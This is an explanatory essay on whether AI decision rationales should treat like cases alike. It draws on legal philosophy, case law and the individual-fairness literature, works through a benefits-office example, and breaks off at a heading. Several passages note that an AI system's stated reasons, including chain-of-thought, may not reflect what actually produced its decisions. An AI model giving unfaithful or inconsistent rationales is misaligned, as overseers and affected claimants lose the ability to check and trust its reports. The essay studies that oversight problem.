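# Should AI Rationales Have to Treat Like Cases Alike?

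## What does it mean to hold AI rationales to this standard?

"Treat like cases alike" is the principle of justice that anyone who makes decisions about other people should give the same result in cases that are the same in the respects that matter. Versions of this principle require courts and public agencies to decide similar cases similarly or explain why they did not. AI systems now make the same general kind of decision, for example about loans and benefits, and many can write out a reason for each one. The people who oversee these systems therefore have to decide whether to hold the written reasons to the principle too.

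### The maxim and the practice behind it

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he treats a distribution as just when the ratio between two people's shares matches the ratio between the people themselves. He writes that quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He adds that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but democrats take merit to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls the principle "formal equality" and describes it as generally accepted, though people disagree about which respects should count in deciding who is equal.

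H.L.A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, discusses the maxim in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He adds "and treat different cases differently", but observes that even then the maxim remains "an empty form" until somebody says which resemblances matter. It would be unjust to punish red-haired murderers differently from others, and just as unjust to ignore the difference between the sane and the insane. Hart thinks this problem is much smaller for an official applying a law than for a critic judging one, because the law itself specifies which resemblances are relevant when it is applied. An AI system that applies a benefits rule is in the official's position, at least to begin with.

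The maxim is enforceable because judges generally publish the reasons for their decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how those reasons inform later decision-makers who use the case as a precedent, an earlier decision that constrains how later cases may be decided. A later party can argue that the reason given for somebody else applies to her as well. Not every decision has to come with reasons, though. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that in the United States, a judge must explain a criminal sentence but need say little or nothing when ruling on a request for a hearing, and that nobody can compel a jury to explain itself.

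Where reasons do exist, later parties use them. In December 2003 Westar Energy, a utility company, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, to accept a corrected form almost a year after the deadline. The Commission refused, although it had accepted a similar late correction from another utility. Westar went to court and won. In *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency that has made an exception once must do the same in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction between the two cases". The Commission had cited the text of its deadline and the trouble of recalculating everybody's bills, but those points applied equally to both companies and so could not explain the different outcomes. It also said that its own auditors had delayed the other utility,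 which would have been a real difference, but the record held no evidence for it. When the Commission's lawyer offered a new reason at the hearing, the judges replied that it came too late.

The same Commission lost another case about lateness in July 2026. In *American Whitewater v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit vacated the Commission's refusal to let a river recreation group join a proceeding about a dam after the deadline. The court accepted the Commission's reading of its own rule but, over a partial dissent, ruled against it because it had applied its past decisions on late entry inconsistently and had not given a reasoned explanation.

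### Rationales and overseers

A rationale here is the reason an AI system states for a decision, whether or not that reason caused the decision. An explanation written after the system has decided cannot have influenced the decision, though it may still describe it correctly. Many current language models also write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because a language model computes each new word from the words before it.

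A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the decision, and two rationales can be consistent with each other even if neither is faithful. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, judge that current methods of explaining AI outputs, including monitoring chains of thought, are often unreliable and fail to capture why a system produced what it did. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people also explain their own decisions badly after the fact.

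A separate program can also write the explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that regulation treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system it explains. In their scheme, the explanation system produces a human-readable rule that makes its own predictions. An inspector can count how often the rule and the AI system agree, both on the original case and on slight variations of it.

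When several texts could serve as the rationale, somebody has to decide which one is official. This was easy for the *Westar* court, which looked to the agency's order and ignored what the lawyer added later. For an AI system, the natural counterpart to the order is the explanation given to the person affected, because a later claimant could cite it. A developer looking for faults might care more about the chain of thought.

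An overseer is a person or body with authority to check an AI system's decisions and demand changes. Regulators, courts and auditors can all be overseers, and so can the deployer who runs the system or the developer who built it. A court usually sees only the decision that somebody appealed and any earlier decisions the parties find, while a deployer can log every decision and a developer can alter the model. Kolt and colleagues expect academic experts and civil society groups to do much of the testing of AI systems against legal standards, but those experts and groups are overseers in this sense only if someone gives them the power to demand changes.

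### Four kinds of consistency

Take an AI system that decides whether a benefits office should excuse a late claim. The office's rule lists four factors, that is, features of a case that count for one outcome or the other. A hospital stay and a short delay count in favour of excusing the claimant. An earlier late claim and a written warning count against. The system has decided two cases:

| | Factors for excusing | Factors against | Decision | Rationale |
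|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | hospital stay, short delay | earlier late claim | excused | "because of the hospital stay" |
| Case B | hospital stay | earlier late claim | refused | "because of the earlier late claim" |

Something looks wrong with this pair, but saying what takes some care, because "consistent" can mean at least four things.

1. The system decides the same case the same way twice. If the office submits the file in Case A on Monday and again on Tuesday, the claimant gets the same answer.
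2. Different deciders decide the same case the same way. Two models, or a model and a human caseworker, agree about Case A.
3. Similar cases get the same outcome.
4. Similar cases get compatible reasons.

Deciding the same file twice is a serious test for language models, because developers usually build some randomness into how the models choose words. The test rarely comes up for human officials. Kolt and colleagues warn that such systems could make high-stakes decisions more arbitrary.

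In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), Bex and Prakken, two Dutch researchers in AI and law, distinguish two meanings of consistency. It can mean that different judges would decide the same case the same way, or that the same or different judges decide similar cases the same way. They point out that the second implies the first, since nothing is more similar to a case than the case itself. By that logic, the second also covers one decider who sees the same file twice, a situation they do not list separately.

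The converse does not hold, because judges can agree about every case and still treat like cases differently. Bex and Prakken suppose that every judge gets the same prediction algorithm and an order to follow it. Any two judges will then agree about any given case, but the algorithm may still separate cases that lawyers would call alike, perhaps because of a difference in wording that has no legal weight. A benefits office that replaces forty caseworkers with one model is in much the same position. The change ends disagreement among caseworkers but does not show whether similar claimants get similar answers.

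Now back to Cases A and B. If an overseer looks only at outcomes, there is nothing to complain about. The claimant in Case A had a short delay and the claimant in Case B did not, and a sensible office could well excuse the one and refuse the other. The trouble is in the reasons. In Case A the system treated a hospital stay as enough to excuse somebody with an earlier late claim. In Case B it treated an earlier late claim as enough to refuse somebody with a hospital stay. Both features are present in both cases, and the two rationales rank them in opposite orders. (Formal models of precedent make this notion of ranking exact.)

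Reasons can conflict even when the outcomes match. Suppose the system excuses two claimants for filing late, each of whom had a hospital stay and a short delay. One letter states that only the hospital stay mattered, however long the delay. The other states that only the length of the delay mattered and that illness is no excuse. A later claimant who spent a month in hospital and filed very late can't tell from these letters whether she will be excused. Citing different facts does not by itself create a conflict, since "because of the hospital stay" and "because the delay was short" are compatible if either would have been enough.

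Rationales can also be consistent when the outcomes differ. Suppose the system had written in Case A that a hospital stay and a short delay together outweigh an earlier late claim, and in Case B that a hospital stay without a short delay does not. A single policy would then produce both outcomes.

### The standard in working form

The standard at issue concerns reasons. It runs as follows:

If a system gives reason R for an outcome, it must reach the same outcome in later cases where R is present, or identify a relevant difference. It must then treat that difference as relevant in further cases.

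Two cases are relevantly alike when they share the features that matter to the decision under the rule or purpose being applied. A relevant difference is a difference in one of those features, not in something like the claimant's surname.

Suppose the system decided Case A first and excused the claimant because of the hospital stay. The claimant in Case B also had a hospital stay, so the system must excuse him or name a relevant difference. It refused him, citing his earlier late claim. But the claimant in Case A also had an earlier late claim, so the system has not named a difference. The Commission made the same mistake in *Westar* when it relied on points that applied to both companies.

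The system could have given a better answer by writing that the delay here, unlike the one in Case A, was not short. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, which means declining to follow it by pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. In research on explainable AI, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes a closely related method, in which explanations compare a case with a similar one that had a different outcome and identify the facts that separate them.

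It is easy to name a difference, however, because almost any two files differ somewhere, and a fluent language model can be relied on to find where. The standard therefore also requires the system to apply that difference consistently in later cases. Once the system has said that a hospital stay outweighs an earlier late claim only when the delay is short, it may not excuse the next long-delayed claimant with the same record "because of the hospital stay". It would have to find a further difference, which would then bind it too. A system that invents distinctions as it goes along should eventually either contradict one of them or end up with a policy so contorted that an overseer will notice.

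A system can meet the standard by applying a bad policy evenly. Hart similarly points out that officials can justly administer an unjust statute. A system can also meet the standard with rationales that had nothing to do with how it reached its decisions. The word "later" assumes that decisions come in an order, as they do in courts. A system that handles thousands of claims in parallel may not have an order, in which case the overseer must impose one, for instance by timestamp, or check the whole set of decisions at once.

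### Where the proposal comes from

The demand that AI explanations account for differences between cases is older than today's chatbots. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, held that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the decision, by answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and "Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or vice versa?" The "vice versa" covers the second half of Hart's principle, which concerns different cases that a decider wrongly treats alike.

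They illustrate the question about similar-looking cases with a bank, which may consider income when deciding on a loan and may even treat it as decisive. But the bank should not give income more weight for one applicant than for another in apparently similar circumstances, since that would make its decisions harder to predict and trust. They also think that giving a reason creates expectations. If an applicant is told that her income was the determining factor in a refusal, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect to get the loan. They limit this to related situations, so an explanation about a frail, elderly patient need not carry over to a young patient with cancer. Overall, they recommended holding AI systems, for now, to about the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans.

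The more recent source is legal alignment, the research field that Kolt and colleagues survey. Alignment research generally tries to make AI systems act as people intend and as ethics requires. Legal alignment draws on law to do this. It takes the content of legal rules as a target for AI behaviour, borrows methods of legal interpretation to guide AI reasoning, and uses legal institutions as a model for handling problems of trust and control. Kolt and colleagues distinguish this from legal regulation, which puts duties on the people and companies that build or use AI. The standard above could be applied through either approach. A developer could train a system to respect its earlier reasons, or a regulator could require deployers to check that it does.

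In Kolt and colleagues' account, the duty to give reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials decide in real time. They suggest that requiring legally valid justifications from AI systems could serve a similar purpose once direct human oversight is no longer practical. They do not say there what should happen when two justifications are each acceptable by themselves but conflict with each other, as in Cases A and B.

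Caputo takes the comparison with courts further. In an essay he first drafted in 2024, he argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges, and that training data guides a model as precedent guides a court. The analogy helps explain how a model reaches its answers, but it is less helpful to the claimant in Case B. She could look up a precedent, quote its reasoning and demand that the office follow it or explain why it didn't. She can do none of this with a training set. The closest thing she has to a precedent is the letter sent to the claimant in Case A.

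## Why should like cases be treated alike?

Suppose the claimant in Case B gets hold of that letter, which shows that the office excused somebody else's late claim because of a hospital stay. She was in hospital too. If the office's rule entitles her to the same result, she can rely on the rule and doesn't need the letter. If it doesn't, why should another person's good luck help her? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, theorists disagree about what gives arguments from precedent their rational force, and even about whether they have any.

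### The charge of emptiness

Peter Westen, an American law professor, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the maxim has no content until somebody brings in outside values to determine who counts as alike, and that it is superfluous afterwards. Steven Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), sets out the reasoning before attacking it. In outline:

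1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "alike" means that, the maxim applies to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "alike" means that, everybody must get the same treatment, which is absurd.
3. So "alike" must mean alike in the respects that morally matter.
4. Nobody can read those respects off the world. They come from a moral or legal rule that prescribes some treatment for people with certain features.
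5. Put the rule back into the maxim and it becomes: people for whom a rule prescribes the same treatment should get the treatment it prescribes.

The last line is true, but only because it repeats itself. Christopher Peters illustrates this in *Foolish Consistency* (1996) with a statute that lets people practise law if, and only if, they pass the bar exam. X and Y both pass, so both may practise. You can work this out by checking each person's score, without comparing X with Y.

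Westen concluded that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm". He was not the first to find the maxim empty. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, written for a 2018 symposium, Schauer lists Hart and Kenneth Winston among the scholars who showed this, and Winston's article came out in 1974, eight years before Westen's.

Burton replies that Westen takes rules for granted. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but the word "speech" does not settle whether it protects somebody who hangs the Governor in effigy. A court has to judge whether hanging an effigy is more like criticising the Governor in public or more like hanging a person. If equality is empty because it depends on rules, then rules are empty too, because applying them depends on comparisons. Burton thinks an argument with this result proves too much.

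He seems to be right about rules with open-ended terms. A benefits office that must excuse late claims for "good cause" will have to compare claimants sooner or later. But Westen can accept this and keep most of his point. Courts may be unable to do without comparisons, but the maxim still doesn't help them choose which comparisons to make. (What could help is a question for the next section.)

Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, concedes more to Westen. He imagines police who leave white citizens' demonstrations alone but break up those of black citizens. The black demonstrators may well complain of unequal treatment, but they would hardly be satisfied if the police started breaking up everybody's demonstrations, because they want the right to demonstrate. Waldron disagrees with Westen about where rules come from. He thinks people arguing over which rules to have often need the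 idea that all human beings have equal worth. That idea is much richer than the maxim, but it mainly guides whoever writes the benefits rule and gives little guidance to a system that applies the rule.

Other defenders relied on examples. Peters discusses several from the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky, including a real one in which San Francisco's supervisors refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and granted them to 79 of 80 white applicants. Peters says the wrong was refusing people permits because they were Chinese, not failing to treat like cases alike. On this view, the 79 permits are excellent evidence of the injustice but not part of it.

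### A version with content

Peters thinks the defenders had a better principle in mind than the one they wrote down. In his formulation, the fact that one person received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give the same treatment to anyone identically situated. In the bar exam example, X fails but becomes a lawyer because a clerk records a pass. Y gets the same failing score, and the clerk records it correctly. The traditional maxim gives Y no argument for admission, since the statute requires refusing both of them, but under the new principle X's admission is a reason to admit Y.

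So the maxim can have content, but Peters thinks courts should still reject it. He argues first that ordinary justice already explains whatever bothers us about Y's treatment. For example, inconsistent decisions may have bad consequences, such as shaking confidence in the courts or upsetting people's plans. Second, he argues that the principle contradicts itself, because giving Y the same wrong treatment as X means treating Y differently from everybody who got the right treatment. Third, he argues that the principle makes Y's complaint depend on luck, since Y would have had nothing to complain about if Y had applied before X.

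The second argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who regards equal treatment as one reason among several can accept that comparisons can give reasons on both sides. The point about luck is harder to answer, especially for AI systems, because the order in which a server processes two files has nothing to do with what either claimant deserves.

*Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality* (Peters, 2000) describes a parent who gives Emily chocolate cake after dinner, then decides that this was a mistake. Emily has left for drama club when Andy comes home, eats his dinner and asks for cake. The children are identically situated, and neither will find out what the other got. Anyone who thinks the parent still has some reason, however small, to give Andy cake believes that equal treatment matters apart from its consequences. Peters suspects that many people believe this, though he thinks they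 are mistaken. Kent Greenawalt, another critic of Westen, observes that people who are treated worse than an equal often feel wronged even when they got what they deserved, and he expects good decision-makers to make some concession to that feeling. Peters regards soothing that feeling as another good consequence of equal treatment.

Johnson and Jordan (2025) give the maxim's defenders only partial support. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, they formalise the maxim and derive from it both Aristotle's principle of proportion and a principle of Ronald Dworkin's, discussed below. They conclude that the maxim is not vacuous, but also that it decides far more cases than we would want it to, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. This is the opposite of Westen's complaint that the maxim does too little.

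### Where reasons run out

By the early 2000s, legal scholars were questioning the maxim itself. Strauss (2002) and Andrei Marmor (2004) did so in their titles, *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* and *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* Marmor's paper was a draft that appeared in *Legal Theory* the following year. Marmor, a legal philosopher, writes only about judges. He starts from a position close to Westen's. If the reasons that apply to two similar cases settle both of them, those reasons will produce similar rulings without any further principle. The maxim makes a difference of its own only where the reasons leave the result open, and Marmor describes three kinds of case where they do.

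The first involves an arbitrary choice. A court sends an armed robber to prison for 10 years. Any sentence from 8 to 12 years would have been proportionate, and there was no reason to choose 10 over the others. Another court then gives 12 years to a second robber, whose case is identical in every relevant respect. He can't complain that 12 years is excessive, but can he complain that it is unfair, given what the first robber got?

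In the second kind, a court must choose between incommensurable values, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose one ruling does more for economic efficiency, the other does more for the environment, and the first court chooses efficiency. Should a later court feel bound by that choice?

The third kind comes from vagueness. Suppose a teacher exaggerates a struggling student's talents to encourage him. At some point exaggeration becomes dishonesty, but nobody can say where. If a court has called one borderline act dishonest, must the next court say the same about an act just like it?

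Marmor tests two justifications for treating like cases alike. One is that people should be able to see that justice is done. If judges are free to depart from the 10-year sentence, a robber who gets 12 may reasonably suspect prejudice, and uniform sentences would remove that suspicion. Uniformity also publicly affirms that the law treats people equally. Marmor accepts these points but gives them little weight, because concerns about appearances are easily outweighed and we employ judges partly for their discretion. Detailed public reasons, appeals and other checks would probably reassure people better. Even if uniformity were required, a prejudiced judge could find some way to distinguish the earlier case, and this problem matters a good deal for the design of consistency tests.

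The other justification is that people rely on past rulings, and courts should protect their expectations. Marmor thinks this justification may be much stronger, but it risks being circular. An expectation about the law is legitimate partly because legal practice supports it, so unless courts already treat like cases alike, nobody is entitled to expect them to. One reply is that courts should create such expectations because predictability is good. Predictability is sometimes good, since people need to know their taxes in advance to plan, but it is less obvious that robbers need to know whether they face 10 years in prison or 12.

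Predictability also has drawbacks. When two values are incommensurable, Marmor sees two reasons to let courts decide similar cases differently. Courts may learn from the results, since the effects of a ruling can take decades to appear. They can also serve different populations, whose preferences between the values may reasonably differ.

He accepts that coherence supports the maxim in one kind of case. Suppose a court requires clauses that exempt a company from liability to be reasonable, because customers have little power over standard contracts. A later court must decide whether to limit the damages that such contracts fix in advance. The old reason doesn't strictly apply, but a similar one does, and accepting it would make the law more coherent. However, this requires a large body of earlier decisions. One or two rulings wouldn't favor a particular outcome, because any two propositions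 that don't contradict each other can belong to some coherent set.

Marmor ends by admitting that all this is "very inconclusive", but he thinks the question of whether like cases should be treated alike should not have a conclusive answer.

### Integrity and a bet on precedent

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, was more confident. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he argued that government should act on a coherent set of principles and extend to everyone the standards of justice it uses for some. He called this integrity. In his best argument for it, he imagined a divided legislature that compromises on abortion by making it a crime only for women born in even years. Each side might prefer this to losing outright. Almost everyone would still find the law outrageous, and Dworkin thought only a commitment to integrity could explain why.

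Peters replies that integrity fits legislation better than it fits courts, and that it is really just ordinary justice. The birth-year statute seems to support the second point. A woman's year of birth is irrelevant to whether she should go to prison, and one can object to the law on that ground without appealing to a separate ideal of coherence.

Schauer defends something close to integrity but thinks the maxim is a poor way to reach it. Cases are rarely identical, so a judge who follows precedent usually has to ignore differences between them, including relevant ones. A pass/fail course likewise gives the same grade to excellent and barely adequate work. Schauer values precedent largely because it makes judges treat unlike cases alike, which brings stability and holds together a court whose members disagree.

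*Precedent and Fairness* offers a different defence. It argues that fairness favours treating like cases alike when that means treating both correctly, and that a court is, in general, as likely to be right now as it was last time. Following the earlier decision and departing from it therefore have the same chance of being correct, but only following it has a chance of being fair as well, so the court should follow it. This argument depends heavily on the equal odds, which are plausible when one version of a model decides both cases. If the developer has since replaced it with a more accurate model, the odds are no longer equal, and the argument no longer shows that the earlier decision should be followed. This is part of the larger problem of when to abandon a bad precedent.

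### What carries over to an AI system

All these are arguments about fairness, in which the second person has a complaint because she was treated differently. When an AI system makes the decision, the complaint still makes sense, but it is more naturally directed at the office that uses the system. The same goes for integrity, since a government that owes its citizens coherent treatment owes it whether it acts through caseworkers or software. Two competing banks don't owe their customers coherence between one bank's decisions and the other's, even if both bought the same model.

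Expectations also depend on the institution. A claimant can legitimately rely on past decisions if the office publishes them and promises to stand by them. If the office keeps its letters confidential and changes models every few months, she has little to rely on.

The worry about hidden bias applies more easily to AI, since a claimant may suspect a model of prejudice just as she may suspect a judge. Marmor's preferred remedy is to have judges publish detailed reasons rather than bind them to earlier results. But published reasons reassure people only if they are the real ones, and it is uncertain whether an AI system's stated reasons are.

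Marmor's case against uniformity is also weaker for AI models. He notes that judicial experiments are pointless unless somebody monitors the effects. When a model's answers vary because of randomness in its choice of words, the variation isn't an experiment unless somebody set one up, and it won't follow the preferences of different communities. There may be good reasons to let two offices adopt different policies, but they don't support letting one office's model switch between policies from one file to the next.

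### Contradiction as evidence

An overseer can also use the maxim to learn how a system decides, because an inconsistency can be evidence about that even if nobody was treated unfairly. Peters comes close to this when he says that the different treatment of X and Y reveals an injustice to one of them, since the same criteria applied to both. Marmor's open cases limit that inference. In those cases two decisions can differ without either being wrong, as with the robbers' sentences of 10 and 12 years.

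Stated reasons are better evidence than outcomes. Suppose the second judge writes that he chose 12 years instead of 10 because the robber carried a gun. If the first robber also carried a gun, the gun cannot explain the extra two years. The judge's explanation is then defective, even though 12 years may be an acceptable sentence. He could have written, without contradicting anything, that any sentence from 8 to 12 years was proportionate and that he picked 12. Marmor's own account of coherence fits this example, since it calls for applying reasons consistently but permits different results where the reasons don't settle the outcome.

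Cases A and B have the same defect, since no single ranking of a hospital stay and an earlier late claim produces both letters. Perhaps the short delay mattered in Case A and the letter left it out. Perhaps the system responded to something that neither letter mentions, such as the order of the facts in the file. It may also have chosen at random, or somebody may have changed the policy between the two decisions, in which case a full explanation would have to include the change. Under any of these explanations, at least one stated reason was incomplete or was not the real one. Reading "because of the hospital stay" to mean only that the stay helped would remove the contradiction, but it would also concede that the reason was incomplete.

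Westen objected that the maxim cannot show how to treat anyone until somebody supplies a rule. That objection does not apply here, because the system has supplied a rule in its own rationale and the overseer is asking only whether the system follows it. Westen also held that equal treatment is a logical consequence of applying a rule to everyone it covers. If he is right, the logic that makes the maxim useless as a source of rights also makes it a reliable check, because a system that treats two people unequally when its rule covers them in the same way cannot have applied that rule to both.

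Philosophers have a related test for moral judgments, which is whether they are universalizable. Waldron describes a party guest, the only redhead in the room, who announces that redheads should get double helpings of cake. His judgment is universalizable only if he would say the same in any relevantly similar case and did not pick the criterion to suit himself. One way to check is to invite more redheads and see whether he still says that all redheads should get double helpings.

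This use of the maxim needs no court, no published precedents and no promise to the public. It would work even on a system that sorts telescope images, whose decisions can't wrong anyone. But the contradiction between the two letters doesn't show which of them is defective, or that the claimant in Case B should have won. To settle that, someone still has to decide whether a short delay ought to matter.

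## What makes two cases relevantly alike?

If any difference between two cases can count, people can defend any pair of decisions as consistent. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for doing the same. The parent explains that the cases differ because one of the children has a missing tooth. The difference is real, but it has nothing to do with who deserves a reward for cleaning. The short delay in Case A is a better candidate for a relevant difference, but somebody still has to explain why.

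### The snail in the ginger beer

In 1928 May Donoghue drank some ginger beer from an opaque bottle that a friend had bought for her in a café in Paisley, Scotland. When the friend poured out the rest, Donoghue said, a decomposed snail came with it, and she fell ill. She had no contract with anybody because she had bought nothing, but she sued the manufacturer. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that a manufacturer could be liable to someone in her position.

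Which later cases are like hers depends on how a court describes the ginger beer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a court could call it a beverage, something people consume, a product made for people to use, or anything that can hurt someone when its maker is careless. All four descriptions are true. The first covers lemonade but not tinned salmon, the second covers salmon but not clothing, and the last covers a car with bad brakes.

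*Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936) soon followed, brought by a man who had developed dermatitis from chemicals left in his woollen underwear. The manufacturer argued that the snail case applied only to food and drink. The Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from Australia, saw no logical difference between a harmful thing that people swallow and one that they wear.

Lawyers call this the problem of levels of generality, and the benefits office faces it too. "Because of the hospital stay" could mean that the claimant was a hospital patient, that she was too ill to fill in a form, or that something beyond her control kept her from filing. Suppose that in Case C, a woman with an earlier late claim files late because she spent two weeks beside her child's hospital bed. The reason in Case A applies to her only if the office reads it in the third way.

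### How lawyers choose

The usual method is to look for the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, which is the part of a decision's reasoning that binds later cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trustee wrongly transfers trust property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't suspect the breach, and a court orders the recipient to return it. The ratio might be that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it. But judges rarely identify the ratio of their own decisions, and when they do, later courts need not follow their exact words.

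Some theorists therefore ignore the judge's wording and look for the facts that were necessary for the result. This doesn't settle how generally to describe those facts either. The recipient paid nothing, so he also paid less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted and less than the best price on the market. A later recipient who paid half the market price is like him under some of these descriptions and unlike him under others. One has to go back to the court's reasoning to choose between the descriptions.

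Another method is to look in that reasoning for the principle that justified the decision. If the manufacturer in the snail case was liable because customers can't inspect the contents of an opaque bottle, then underwear containing invisible chemicals is relevantly similar. This helps explain why judges give their reasons at such length. But a consideration that was absent from the first case can outweigh the principle in a new one, so the principle can't be the only test of likeness.

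Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher, proposed in 2005 that a precedent records a court's judgment about the balance of reasons. On this view the losing side's facts matter as well. The recipient of the trust property had acted in good faith, and the court decided that this was not enough. A later recipient can't escape the precedent by pointing to his own good faith, but he might if he had also used the property as security for a loan. (The formal models of precedent in the next section build on this idea.)

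When no ratio covers the new case, lawyers argue by analogy. Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) traced how American and English judges worked out, one case at a time, which products were dangerous enough to make their manufacturers liable to strangers. Harvard University's *How Reasoning By Analogy Works in Law* gives a simplified version. Suppose courts have held that trains are inherently dangerous and wagons are not, and then someone invents the car. A car is made of metal, like a train, but is about as long as a wagon and has four wheels. It belongs with the wagon if trains are dangerous because a string of carriages is hard to control, but with the train if they are dangerous because they hit things at speed. So even comparing physical features requires some view about why the law treats trains as dangerous.

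Whether two cases are alike also depends on the question being decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that knives are analogous to guns if the issue is weapons and to teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, a thief stole valuables from a passenger's cabin, and the court had to decide whether the steamboat was more like an inn, whose owner was strictly liable for such thefts, or a sleeper train, whose owner was not. The court thought innkeepers were held liable because guests place a great deal of trust in them. It chose the inn because passengers place similar trust in steamboat operators.

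Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, defended this way of arguing in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993). He thought its great advantage was that judges who disagree about fundamental theory can still agree, using fairly specific principles, that two cases belong together. That seems right about courts with several judges, but it rests on the assumption that the judges share a sense of what matters.

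### Is analogy a kind of reasoning?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, also American law professors, deny that distinctively analogical reasoning exists in law. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) they argue roughly as follows. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so a judge needs a way to pick out the important ones. If she uses a rule, the rule decides the case and the comparison adds nothing. If she doesn't, she is only reporting an intuition, and the earlier case has not constrained her. This is close to Westen's argument against equality, applied to analogy.

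Stevens defends analogy but thinks that many of its other defenders have no good account of what makes two cases relevantly alike. Levi wrote that finding similarity or difference is "the function of each judge", which doesn't explain how to do so. Lloyd Weinreb appealed to intuitions trained by experience, but a judge's intuitions may also come from her politics, her biases or her mood. Scott Brewer tested an analogy by asking whether a rule derived from it was justified, which largely concedes that the analogy depends on the rule. Schauer once hoped that ordinary social categories would show which similarities count. He gave up this idea because language has so many categories that almost any two things share one.

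Stevens's answer is that the earlier judge has already done much of the selecting. As Rigoni (2021) describes her method in *AA-RM Wrestling*, a later judge may not treat as irrelevant the aspects of the case that the earlier opinion established as relevant. The later judge must find something in the new case to match every aspect in the ratio, and then ask whether any legally relevant difference remains. Suppose a court has held that a mother is close enough to her child to claim for emotional distress when the child is hurt, and a kindergarten teacher now brings a similar claim. The judge may have no ready rule about closeness to apply. Comparing the two relationships makes the judge ask what mattered about the mother, and Stevens thinks this helps judges notice readings of both cases that they would otherwise miss.

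This is a good defence of analogy as a way of finding reasons, but how well analogy checks them depends on how well the earlier opinion was written. Rigoni compares Stevens's method with a rival rule-based model and finds that neither explains how the initial set of possibly relevant features is chosen. Somebody has to turn testimony and documents into a list of features before either method can start. Alexander and Sherwin accept that their alternative, strict rules, leaves no room for distinguishing cases, although courts do it all the time.

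The objection is more serious for an AI system than for a judge. A language model can produce a plausible similarity between almost any two files on request, and an overseer has no reason to assume that what makes it plausible is relevant to the benefits rule.

### Likeness as a number

Computer scientists have tried to make the maxim precise enough for a machine to check. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed a definition now known as individual fairness. A decision rule M is fair if, for every two people x and y,

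D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the rule gives to each possible outcome for person x. D measures how differently the rule treats two people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d measures how different they are for the purposes of the task. D may not be greater than d.

When the only outcomes are "excused" and "refused", D is the difference between two people's chances of being excused. If d puts two claimants 0.1 apart and the first has an 80% chance, the second must have a chance between 70% and 90%. If a system always gives the same answer to the same file, every chance is 0 or 1, so it may excuse one claimant and refuse another only if d puts them at least 1 apart. A strict 14-day limit would therefore violate the condition unless d treats delays of 14 and 15 days as completely different. The office could instead lower a claimant's chances a little with each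 day of delay, but then it would be deciding claims partly at random.

The condition also captures only "treat like cases alike", not Hart's addition that different cases should be treated differently. An office that refuses everybody satisfies it, whatever d is.

The choice of d almost entirely determines what the condition requires. If d is 0 for every pair of people, everybody must get the same treatment. If d is 1 for any two people who differ at all, the condition permits everything, including the cruel parent's treatment of her children. These are the two absurd readings of "alike" that Westen's argument began with.

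A sensible d lies somewhere in between, but the inequality doesn't specify where. Among the listed factors, cases A and B differ only in the short delay. If d gives that difference a weight of 1, the system may excuse the first claimant and refuse the second, but if the weight is 0, it must treat them the same. Dwork and her colleagues recognised this difficulty. They wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

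Even after somebody has chosen the features, measuring the distance between two cases can mislead, because distance has no direction and legal differences usually favour one side. Rigoni gives the example of a court that lets a minor cancel a contract even though he looks like an adult. Suppose the next minor looks young for his age. If the measure counts appearance, this difference increases the distance between the cases, which leaves more room to treat the second minor differently. But his claim is stronger than the first minor's, because the other party can't say that he looked like an adult.

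Counting shared features is no more reliable. In another of Rigoni's examples, somebody slips on an icy pavement outside a business. The case shares three features with an earlier case that the injured person won and four with one that the business won, so a simple count favours the business. But one of the three is that the ice covered the whole width of the pavement, which may matter more than a traffic cone or the time of day. Rigoni suggests using past decisions to weight the features, but admits that no realistic collection of cases would be enough to rank every feature.

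### Close in wording

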